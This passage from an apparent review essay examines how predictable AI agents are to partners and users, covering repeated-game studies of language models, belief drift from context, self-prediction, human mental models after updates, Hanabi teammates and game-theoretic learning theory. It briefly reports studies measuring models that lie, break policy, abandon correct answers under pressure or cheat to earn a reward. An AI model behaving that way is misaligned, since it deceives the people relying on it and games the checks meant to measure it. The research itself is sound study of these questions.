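Here A is the agent's next choice and R is which relationship the agent is in. The left side is the uncertainty of a newcomer who knows only the average rate. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of an established partner, who knows how this relationship has turned out, and the second is how much that knowledge reduces uncertainty. For GPT-OSS-120B, the newcomer's uncertainty is about 0.93 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss, while the established partner's is about 0.07 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty is about which relationship the agent is in, and a few rounds of play would remove most of it.

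So the second step of the argument, that partners lack the agent's history, mostly fails in these games, because the record held only the players' own moves, which both sides had seen. A partner might still be unable to work out what a model would do with that record, but once play has settled it hardly needs to, because it can predict very well by assuming the model will do the same as last time. Prediction is still hard for people who have to decide before the relationship starts. For example, a bakery choosing a new mill can't tell from the mill agent's other customers whether it will be the lucky one in three.

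A partner also learns very little about the agent's rule from a settled relationship. If Llama-4-Scout has defected for sixty rounds, its partner can predict round sixty-one with confidence and still not know that the same model would cooperate 88 per cent of the time if most of its record were different.

Some models follow simple rules even when they can see the full history of play. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and four other models played ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the defection. The punishing mill followed the same rule, and anyone who knew the rule could have predicted every move. The rule was also sensible in this game, because permanent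 defection is an equilibrium when the last round is known.

GPT-4 did worse at taking turns. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to do the same thing but disagree about what. If they match, the player whose favourite they chose earns 10 and the other earns 7. If they don't, both earn nothing. People often solve this by alternating, which earns each player an average of 8.5 a round. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time and GPT-4 averaged 5. The program averaged 3.5, but would have earned 7 a round if it had always chosen GPT-4's favourite.

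When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's next move, it got the alternation right from round five onwards. But it didn't use its predictions to choose its own moves until they had it state one before each choice, after which it began to alternate too. They then had 195 people each play against one of the two versions, and people coordinated more often with the version that predicted first. The original GPT-4 was very predictable, but it coordinated poorly because it didn't adapt.

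However, small changes to the prompt could replace one rule with another. When the researchers told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began forgiving them. Changing the labels on the options and counting the winnings in dollars or coins mostly made no difference, though two of the coin versions produced more cooperation. A partner in a real negotiation can't see the other side's prompt, so it would not know whether it faced the forgiving GPT-4 or the unforgiving one until something had gone wrong. These were also 2023 models in very short games, so the details of their play are weak evidence about current agents.

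### When the history is private

The bakery's agent reads more than its record of deals with the mill. It might also read trade news or argue with another supplier, and the mill wouldn't know about either.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them something else to do, then asked again. To measure behaviour, they also set tasks in which the model had to choose a tool, with each choice implying a position. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7 per cent of the time and its behaviour 40.6 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position much less often (24.9 per cent) but its behaviour about as often (40.0 per cent).

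Reading had smaller effects. After models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, their tool choices on political topics changed in 9 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Doing their own web research affected behaviour similarly. After research, GPT-5 changed its stated view in only 1.7 per cent of cases but its behaviour in 9.9 per cent, so asking for its view would have missed most of the change.

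An agent that often changes its position can still be predictable. When the other model set out to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7 per cent of the time. An observer who knew about the conversation could have predicted a change and been right nearly three times in four, while one who didn't know would have expected the old position and been wrong just as often. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its position about half the time, so even the informed observer would have done little better than chance without also reading the arguments.

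This supports the second step of the argument much better than the games do. Like the uninformed observer, the mill doesn't see what the bakery's agent does elsewhere. Geng and colleagues also found that under persuasion, stated positions shifted within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A check early in a long session would therefore understate how much the agent's actions might later change.

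There is some evidence that drift has a ceiling. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, followed three small or medium-sized open models through conversations in which the model had to stick to a goal or a set of instructions. At each turn they compared its probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model of staying on task. If the gap at turn *t* is Dₜ, they estimated how it changes from turn to turn:

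Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = *a* + *b*Dₜ + noise

If *b* is negative, a large gap tends to shrink and a small one to grow, so the gap settles around −*a*/*b*. They found that it did, and that reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the level at which it settled. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

The equation is weaker evidence than it looks, because *b* would be negative even if the gap were only random noise around a constant level. An unusually large value would usually be followed by a smaller one, with no force pulling the model back. It is more convincing that the gap stayed within a narrow band, though the conversations with conflicting instructions lasted only eight turns. A stable gap helps a partner even when it is large, because people can learn what to expect from a model that is always equally far from GPT-4.1, even though it may be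 bad at following instructions.

### Agents that rewrite their own record

The agents in Liu and colleagues' games could read their history but couldn't edit it. Agents with stored memory can edit theirs, which makes it harder for the mill to predict what they will do. Suppose the two companies have made eighty deals, three of which went badly. The bakery agent's notes might list all eighty, or contain only "supplier unreliable, three failures". The experiment with invented rounds suggests that some models would treat the mill very differently depending on which version they read. Even with a complete record of the deals, the mill might not know what the notes contain.

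If an agent updates its weights from its own experience, any description of it may also go out of date as it learns. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a version of this problem when they fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour to teach them to predict themselves. The training could improve a model's predictions about the behaviour it had trained on, but it also changed that behaviour, so the new model's predictions partly described the old one. The improvement didn't carry over well to other kinds of behaviour. An agent that rewrites its own tools or instructions while it works is a quite different case, but the same difficulty would apply to a self-description it gave its partners.

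### Forecasting a model from tests or from its own account

A partner that can't see an agent's history might still test the agent before dealing with it. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Cuhel, Za and Panos studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in games of cooperation, competition and coordination. After only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios for a model, their method predicts the model's behaviour in cases held back from the calibration with an average R² of 0.51 and a best result of 0.70.

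With an R² of 0.51, a prediction error of 10 points falls to about 7, or to 5.5 at the best R². This is a lot to learn from ten questions, and it means these models' choices follow patterns that generalise. The mill would still face sizeable surprises. A forecast from a short test is also based on the agent as it was before months of dealing had filled its notes.

The same study shows why knowing an agent's instructions may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Models from different families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction about being rational. Cuhel and colleagues also found that models seemed to favour copies of themselves because they expected the copies to make similar choices. A model cooperated just as much with an unfamiliar agent when it had reason to expect that agent's choices to match its own. The bakery's agent might therefore treat the mill's agent differently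 after learning which model the mill's agent runs on, even if the mill had done nothing new.

Other details that should be irrelevant also affect how models behave. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number leaves the strategic problem unchanged, but *More at Stake* (2026) reports that it changes models' choices. When no payoff was above 1, all five models tested cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative. At larger stakes, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told to be cooperative. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise standard strategies for repeated games and applied them to models' choices. The strategies depended on the language of the prompt, sometimes as much as on which model was playing. If the mill tested the bakery's agent in English with prices in pounds, the results might not hold for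 negotiations in French with prices in thousands of euros.

Asking an agent how it will behave takes less effort than testing it, but the answers are poor predictions. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, break a policy or lie, across nine sets of tests. They then had the models predict their own rates in different situations and checked whether the predictions rose and fell with the behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track it at all. The correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves did no worse, at 0.28, and drew less flattering answers. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5,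 were no better at predicting themselves.

Given a record of what a model had done in other situations, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. The best predictions, with a correlation of 0.53, came from averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without using any data on the model in question. So a mill with no access to the bakery's agent could learn something useful by testing other models it can access.

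Predicting a model's behavior from the average of other models works only where models behave alike. The average did well at predicting which subjects a model would find difficult (0.83) and when it would cheat to earn a reward (0.89). It scored only −0.09 and 0.38 on two sets of tests about following policy during long tasks with tools, which are closer to a purchasing agent's work. Models differed most from one another on these tests. Their own predictions were also poor, scoring 0.11 and 0.22 even when they could see the test questions.

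## How well people anticipate AI partners that change

Most agents serve people, who rarely run calibration tests. They see an agent handle a few requests, form an impression of what it can do, and rely on that impression until something goes wrong. Psychologists call this a mental model, a simplified picture of how something works that a person uses to predict it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) consider a person who must accept or reject an AI system's advice. They define that person's mental model as a function *m*(*x*) that marks whether the person trusts the system in each case *x*. The best possible model would mark as trusted exactly the cases the system gets right. People build their mental models from experience, so a change to the system can make those models outdated.

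### Generalising from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations of how it will answer another. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

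For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. According to a statistical model fitted to the responses, they were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). The model also predicts that a right answer to an easy question about colour would barely affect people's confidence on a hard chemistry question, while a wrong one would be more likely to change it. This reasoning is sensible when judging a person, since someone who fails at easy things usually fails at hard ones too.

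Language models often fail at tasks that people expect them to manage after seeing them succeed at others. People who saw Llama-2-70B solve an economics problem about household saving became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football match but failed on an almost identical problem.

To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well each one matched people's expectations. If *y* is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, the score for one question is:

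*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

They averaged this over 500 sampled pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The weight α sets how much mistakes matter and corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested (0.569) for a user who needs to be 50 per cent sure, but the worst (0.379) for one who needs to be 99 per cent sure, behind the much weaker Alpaca-7B (0.392).

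The gap at the top threshold is small. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about those answers. By that measure, people would have been a little over 60 per cent confident in either model's wrong answers. People were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes, although it made fewer of them.

A more capable model can produce more errors in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question, but a user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will give it single-variable problems and get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

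All these models are now old, and the survey showed people only one answer at a time. Newer work suggests that people still generalise too broadly when they interact with an AI for longer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carried expectations from their latest task into the next one, as if they held a single overall picture of the AI. One bad answer after an update could therefore make people trust an agent less on tasks it still does well.

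### When a more accurate model makes a worse partner

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with an online game. Paid workers inspected boxes with the help of an AI called Marvin, which labelled each box as defective or not. Workers could learn when Marvin made mistakes, which might be on every blue square box, for instance. They couldn't learn to spot defects themselves because the true labels were random. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and having the answer computed independently earned nothing.

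Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first. Accepting every label would earn nothing on average, because 80 gains of 4 cents cancel out 20 losses of 16 cents. A worker who had learned to distrust blue squares would accept the other 80 boxes in every hundred and earn $3.20.

Now suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. If the update is compatible, the 15 remaining errors are all on blue squares, perhaps the small ones. If it is incompatible, Marvin gets every blue square right but fails on 15 boxes that the worker had learned to trust. The worker's earnings per hundred boxes would be:

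| | No update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the old mental model | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| After learning the new errors | n/a | $3.40 | $3.40 |

With the incompatible update, the worker still accepts 80 labels, but 65 are right and 15 are wrong, which earns $2.60 and loses $2.40. The worker also computes all 20 blue squares unnecessarily. The team loses almost all of its previous earnings even though Marvin has become more accurate.

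The experiment ran for 150 rounds, with an update at round 75 that raised the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Workers who received an incompatible update, which introduced new errors, did worse than they would have with no update, while a compatible update improved results. Performance dipped after the incompatible update, then levelled off as workers learned the new pattern.

The harm from such an update depends on how long the partnership lasts. In the worked example, a worker who needed 25 boxes to learn the new errors would lose 75 cents in that time and then gain a fifth of a cent per box. The worker would need 375 more boxes to break even, but the experiment had only 75 rounds left. Users might have time to come out ahead if an agent is updated every few months, but they might not if it changes every few hours.

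Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues define compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. For the incompatible update above, that is 65 out of 80, or 0.81. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, and the first gains reduced accuracy only slightly.

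The experiment used a classifier with one fixed job, so it can't show how large the effect is for a language-model agent. Users of an agent that handles many kinds of request have more habits to unlearn when it changes, though they can also notice problems by reading what it writes.

### Rule-based and learned partners in Hanabi

People can also struggle to anticipate an unchanging partner if it acts in unfamiliar ways. The best-known evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give only a few restricted hints as they try to build five stacks in the right order, for up to 25 points. A player has to work out why a partner gave a particular hint.

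In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two agents, without knowing which was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, with a method meant to make it play well with strangers. Scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand.

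Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had scored fewer points with it. One scored 57 points in total with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, and still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. The 19 more experienced players were much harsher on Other-Play than the 10 novices were. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unfamiliar partner. Some versions of Other-Play had also developed private conventions, such as using a colour hint to signal a discard, that nobody could have guessed without watching them play for a long time.

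Later work, however, found that people can prefer a learned partner to one with hand-written rules. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 241 people and eight types of agent. This time people rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly for teamwork, and gave some of their highest ratings to learned agents trained by off-belief learning. In its basic form, this method produces an agent that acts on what the cards and hints literally show, without assuming any shared convention. A newcomer can understand such moves, which may be why people liked these agents.

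The 2025 study also found that people gave higher ratings to agents whose actions were more varied. When an agent that moved at random was excluded, teamwork ratings had a correlation of 0.30 with the entropy of an agent's actions and 0.20 with the score the human and agent achieved together. This kind of entropy ignores the state of the game, so people may still want predictability. An agent that discards on every turn is predictable but useless, while one that plays, discards and hints as the cards require has more varied actions that its partner can still anticipate.

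People reacted badly to moves that looked irrational. They could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. When they marked a card the agent had played, 43 per cent of the time the agent's information already showed that the card wouldn't fit. To keep a person's trust, an agent may therefore have to avoid good moves that look like blunders.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) also found a wide gap in how predictable people thought their partners were. In the study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On a six-point scale, they rated the person and the rule-based agent equally predictable, at 3.7, and the learned agent at 2.3. For overall cooperativeness, they rated the person 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. However, the learned agent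 had trained only with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner typically make more mistakes with anyone else, so its low ratings may reflect poor play as much as unpredictability.

Labeling a partner as an AI can also affect how well a team performs. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams did worse when one member was presented as an AI, even though a human expert was secretly controlling it. The difference appeared in harder tasks but not in easy ones. This effect could influence any comparison between human and AI partners, but it can't explain the gap between two agents that are both known to be machines.

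The "learned" Hanabi agents in these studies had finished learning before people played with them, so their policies were as fixed as SmartBot's. The studies therefore show that people dislike rules they can't work out, but provide no evidence that people dislike a partner that adapts to them.

### Partners that fit themselves to the person

Li, Ni and colleagues tested an adaptive partner in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*. In their computer game, two spaceships try to destroy a fortress. One acts as bait, drawing fire so that the fortress's shield opens, and the other shoots through the gap. The researchers built a library of 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies and paired them in games to find which combinations worked best. The adaptive agent found the library policy closest to the person's play in the last game, then switched to the policy that had worked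 best with it.

They first paired people with fixed agents to check that matching could work. Teams did better when the person played more like the agent's ideal partner, and for people in the shooter role this similarity accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in team performance.

They then recruited 134 people and kept usable data from 71, each of whom played 15 one-minute games. Some played with the adaptive agent, some with a partner that had one fixed policy, and some with a partner whose policy was drawn at random before every game. Among people who played as shooters, teams with the adaptive agent destroyed 42.3 per cent more fortresses than teams with the random partner. The adaptive agent's teams also beat both other groups in games six to eight. But people with a fixed partner caught up as they learned how it played, and over the last ten games the adaptive agent's lead over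 the fixed partner was not statistically significant.

The random and adaptive partners could both change before every game, but only the random one did badly. This suggests that change itself wasn't the main problem, and that it matters a great deal whether the change suits the person. The comparison is imperfect, because the adaptive partner could settle on one policy once the person had settled, while the random one kept switching.

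Adaptation brought no benefit when people played as bait, because the agent classified most of them as the same type and so chose the same shooter policy 90 per cent of the time. Either people played the bait role alike, or the library lacked the types needed to tell them apart.

People also adapt, which can help or hinder. In Li and colleagues' study of two-human teams, players who changed their style with a new partner tended to do better. But when both partners adapt, each may respond to behaviour that the other has already abandoned. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) analyses this mathematically, using the example of an AI assistant joining a group of surgeons. The assistant doesn't know at first whether it has been paired with an experienced surgeon, who may want to work fast, or a novice, who may need to go slowly.

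They prove that the assistant needs to know more than that the surgeons learn sensibly and cooperate well with one another. Many different conventions would fit that description, so the assistant also needs records of how the surgeons actually work together. They propose that it first imitate a typical member of the group while working out what kind of partner it has, then commit to a way of working that suits that partner. They expect people to tolerate the early stage better because the assistant's behaviour will be familiar. That is plausible, but they did not test it with people.

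### Change, notice and control

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, come closest to separating what an agent does from what its partner knows about it. They used a version of the video game Overcooked in which two chefs make and deliver onion soup. During training, they varied the AI chef's reward for particular jobs, such as putting onions in the pot. Players could later set each job to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage", and the chef behaved accordingly. In a first experiment with 59 people, this training also produced a better partner than the standard method in four of five kitchens, even with every setting at neutral.

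In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the chef. They could choose the settings of one, see but not change the settings of another, and neither see nor change those of the third. After each round, they rated the chef on a 21-step scale. With the team's score held constant, showing the settings raised the chef's rating for predictability by 1.76 steps but had no clear effect on how effective or enjoyable people found it. Giving people control raised all three ratings compared with the version with hidden settings, by 2.09 steps for predictability, 1.55 for effectiveness and 1.39 for enjoyment. Most people chose the controllable chef for their final round.

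When people could see a chef's settings, the chefs they controlled seemed no more predictable than the ones they didn't, once the researchers accounted for how well each chef followed its settings. A controllable chef could behave differently from one round to the next, while the other kept the same settings throughout, so the possibility of change did not make a chef seem harder to predict. However, the players chose any changes to the settings themselves. When a chef departed from its settings, people's ratings of its effectiveness and of their enjoyment fell more if they had chosen the settings.

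In three of the five kitchens, people also tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even when different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability. People may also like having a job of their own, or may not have discovered which settings scored best. The experiment recorded how predictable the chef felt to people but didn't ask them to predict its next move.

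Outside the laboratory, people do seem to start learning again when they know that their partner has changed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who chose to move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with the old model, their phrasing of requests had become nearly constant. With the new model it began to vary again, about as much as a typical newcomer's. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people who can't see what an update changed may take longer to correct their mental models and make avoidable errors in the meantime.

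The Marvin example suggests that telling people what changed matters more than telling them that something changed. A worker who hears only that Marvin has changed can keep the old habits and earn 20 cents per hundred boxes, compute every answer and earn nothing, or spend time finding the new errors. A worker who is told exactly which boxes Marvin now gets wrong can earn $3.40 per hundred straight away, the same as after a compatible update. Real changes are harder to describe than Marvin's, and Bansal and colleagues found that people learn an error pattern more easily when it involves fewer features.

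None of these experiments made the same change for two groups and told only one of them about it, so it is still unknown how much being told helps. The benefit probably also depends on what people value in the partner. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots used for emotional support, users typically have no say in updates and no record of what changed, and related research links unstable AI companions to distress and self-doubt. A full description of an update would help a box inspector recover, but it would not restore a chatbot's old manner for someone who had grown attached to it.

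## Can anyone predict an agent that is still learning?

People in those experiments could usually adjust to a partner that changed and then stayed the same. A partner that keeps learning is harder to predict, because it learns partly from whoever is trying to predict it. If the mill's agent expects a large order and raises its price, the bakery's agent sees the new price and may cut the order. Game theorists have studied this loop for decades, mostly with idealised players who reason without error. They have proved that such players can learn to predict each other in some games but not in others.

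### How two learners can come to predict each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that agents who are still learning can come to predict each other. The players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using. After every round, it updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that best predicted what just happened, and it always plays a best response to its beliefs. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players really use, their forecasts become accurate in the long run and play approaches an equilibrium. It is enough that each player gives the others' real strategies some probability above zero, a condition called a "grain of truth".

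An observer can learn the truth quickly even after giving it a low initial probability. Suppose the mill alternates between Monday and Thursday deliveries. The bakery starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance of this and a 99 per cent chance that the mill tosses a coin each week. Every delivery that fits the pattern doubles the odds on alternation, so after seven weeks the bakery thinks alternation more likely than not, and after fourteen it is over 99 per cent sure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a general limit: the total forecasting error over the whole relationship is at most proportional to log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the observer first gave to the truth. Lowering *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 therefore only doubles the limit.

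In this theory, a strategy is a whole policy, so the mill can keep learning and still have a single strategy, as long as its way of learning stays the same.

However, the players learn to predict only what will actually happen. A bakery that mistakenly fears punishment for paying late may keep paying promptly and never discover its mistake. The theorem therefore guarantees action predictability but not rule predictability.

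### Why a grain of truth is hard to come by

A predictor can give some probability to every possible next move and still fail to learn a pattern. A bakery that is certain the mill tosses a coin each week gives some probability to any run of deliveries, including a perfect alternation, but that probability halves with each week of the run. Because the bakery is certain about the coin, it will still forecast even odds after ten years of alternation. To learn the pattern, it has to give some probability from the start to the alternation continuing indefinitely.

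This is hard because the mill is choosing a best response to its own beliefs about the bakery, so each side's beliefs must include a strategy that depends on the other side's beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues describe the resulting loop. Suppose the bakery works out its best response to a list of strategies the mill might use. If that response is missing from the mill's list of possible bakery strategies, the mill could add it. But this changes the mill's beliefs, and perhaps its best response, which may now be missing from the bakery's list. Adding it there can change the bakery's best response, and so on. To avoid this loop, a list must already contain the best responses of players whose beliefs are based on it.

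The economist John Nachbar argued in 1997 that in many games no plausible family of beliefs passes this test. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young illustrate his point with matching pennies. Players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. Suppose each believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to estimate the bias. If A thinks B is even slightly more likely to show heads, A's best response is to show heads for certain, and B reasons in the same way. So neither player ever tosses a coin, though each is sure the other does. More data can't correct this, because neither player ever considered the strategy the other is actually using.

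An onlooker would do much better by guessing that A will repeat its last move. If both players want the prize equally and both start with a slight lean towards expecting heads, A changes sides only seven times in the first 100 rounds, so this guess is right about 93 per cent of the time. After those 100 rounds, B estimates a 52 per cent chance that A will show heads next, when A is certain to show tails. Foster and Young note that players who learn this way can approach the equilibrium of half heads and half tails on average without ever learning to predict each other.

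### A prediction that changes what it predicts

Better learning would fix that mistake, but Foster and Young prove that in some games no way of learning is good enough. If the prize in matching pennies is a dollar, both players can toss fair coins, and each then knows the other's odds exactly, although not which way the coin will land. Foster and Young remove this option by replacing the dollar with an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

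Suppose B has been alternating and seems due to show tails, so A decides to show tails too. If B is also a good predictor, B foresees this and shows heads, and A's prediction fails. The same thing happens whenever either player settles on a definite move, because no pair of definite moves suits both. For both to predict well, at least one must choose at random, and the other must know the odds.

But a player who maximises its payoff chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose B's tastes make it indifferent when A shows heads four times in nine, or about 44.4 per cent of the time. If B forecasts 45 per cent instead, tails is worth slightly more and B will certainly show tails. B's forecast depends only on its starting beliefs and the moves so far, so it can take only a finite number of values in any round. The forecast that would make B indifferent depends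 on its tastes and could fall anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that the two match exactly is zero. At least one player is therefore predicting badly in every round.

This version of the argument covers players who care only about the current round. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn, but it shows only the weaker result that forecasts are badly wrong a positive fraction of the time.

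The theorem has limited relevance to the bakery and the mill because its argument requires a game with no stable pair of definite moves. The delivery day, the disputed invoice and the prisoner's dilemma all have at least one. An agent that guards one of two accounts against a thief does face a game without a stable pair, but it doesn't want the thief to predict it. The argument also requires the players to be exact maximisers. A language-model agent that samples its moves, and picks tails only slightly more often when tails is slightly better, could settle into odds that its opponent forecasts correctly.

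### When the world shifts because others are learning

Most learning algorithms don't model other agents' strategies. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the world is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation will keep having the same range of results. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumption fails when several agents learn together, because each agent's world includes the others, who keep changing. Agents that learn independently often end up defecting against each other.

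The delivery-day game shows how this can go wrong even when both sides want the same thing. Suppose the bakery's staff waited on Monday and the mill's lorry came on Thursday. If each side assumes the other will repeat its choice, the bakery switches to Thursday, the mill switches to Monday, and they keep missing each other every week for as long as both reason this way. If only one of them had switched, they would have met in the second week. Thinking one step further doesn't help if both do it, because each expects the other to switch and so keeps its own day.

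Researchers have built agents that anticipate how a partner will learn and can steer what it learns. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that these methods often assume the partner isn't doing the same. If it is, the agent has to predict a learner that is also predicting how the agent will learn.

### Optimising for a world that will respond

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this problem runs through all of current AI development. Developers train models on fixed text, tune them against fixed rewards and score them on fixed tests, but after release, people, institutions and other programs respond to what the system does. Trivedi and colleagues distinguish these responses from changes that would have happened anyway, such as the seasons. They argue that the responses make one-sided optimisation undermine itself,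 because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past data, the faster others adapt and destroy the pattern.

Suppose the mill has always taken £1 off a sack on Friday afternoons to clear its stock, and the bakery's agent learns to hold back a share *x* of its orders until then. Based on past records, this should save an average of *x* pounds a sack. But the mill notices and cuts the discount to 1 − 1.2*x* pounds. The real saving is then *x* − 1.2*x*², which peaks at about 21p when the agent holds back 42 per cent of its orders. Beyond that point, the saving predicted from past records keeps rising while the real saving falls. An agent that trusted the records completely would hold back all its orders and pay 20p a sack more than if it had held back none.

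Trivedi and colleagues' general version splits the effect of exploiting a pattern harder into two parts:

d*J*/dθ = ∂*J*/∂θ + Σ (∂*J*/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ)

Here *J* is how well the system does after release, θ is how hard it exploits the pattern, and πⱼ is the policy of partner *j*. The first term is the gain if nobody reacts, and the sum is the effect of everyone's reactions. The total is negative if those reactions hurt the system by more than the gain.

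That is correct, but the result depends mostly on its assumptions. The proof assumes that the partners' reactions hurt the system, and in many relationships they help. If the bakery settles on Monday and the mill learns to deliver then, the bakery does better than its past records would have predicted. Trivedi and colleagues' real-world examples are also mixed. They cite evidence that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, which shows that people adapt to a system but not that the system then works less well. Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level harmed customers, but not the sellers who deployed them.

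Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a good enough system could simply predict how others will react: large deployments create situations with no precedent, there are too many interacting parties to model, and people who know a system is predicting them may change their behaviour in response. The last reason is the matching-pennies problem, and whether it applies depends on the game. When two sides want to meet, a forecast that both know about can be self-fulfilling. Their further objection, that even a perfect forecaster would have no right to settle matters for people who had no say, is serious but isn't about prediction.

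### What open-endedness means for an observer

Trivedi and colleagues cite work on open-endedness to support their claim about situations without precedent. In a 2024 position paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. The outputs are novel if an observer whose record stops at some date will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict than the earlier ones. They are learnable if a longer record makes them easier to predict.

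An open-ended agent will, by definition, surprise an observer who relies on an old record of its behavior. The definition also requires that observers who keep watching can keep learning, which helps the agent's partners. A coin-tosser doesn't meet this second requirement, because a record of past tosses doesn't help predict the next one.

The definition covers some very simple systems. Suppose the mill's price rises or falls by £1 at random each week. Someone who uses last week's price as a forecast will be off by £1, while someone who uses last year's will typically be off by about £7, and older prices typically give even larger errors. The price is therefore novel and learnable, even though it follows such a simple rule. An open-ended agent could likewise be predictable enough for a partner that deals with it every week, but very hard to predict for an inspector who last tested it a year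 ago.

### Do language-model agents reach equilibrium?

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) challenges the pessimists most directly. It extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents that choose the way language models seem to. Such an agent draws one of its partner's possible strategies at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and plays a best response to that strategy instead of weighing everything it believes about its partner.

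This costs the agent something while it is still unsure. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, Kang proves that the loss, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is no more than the chance that two separate draws would differ:

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*(*g*)²

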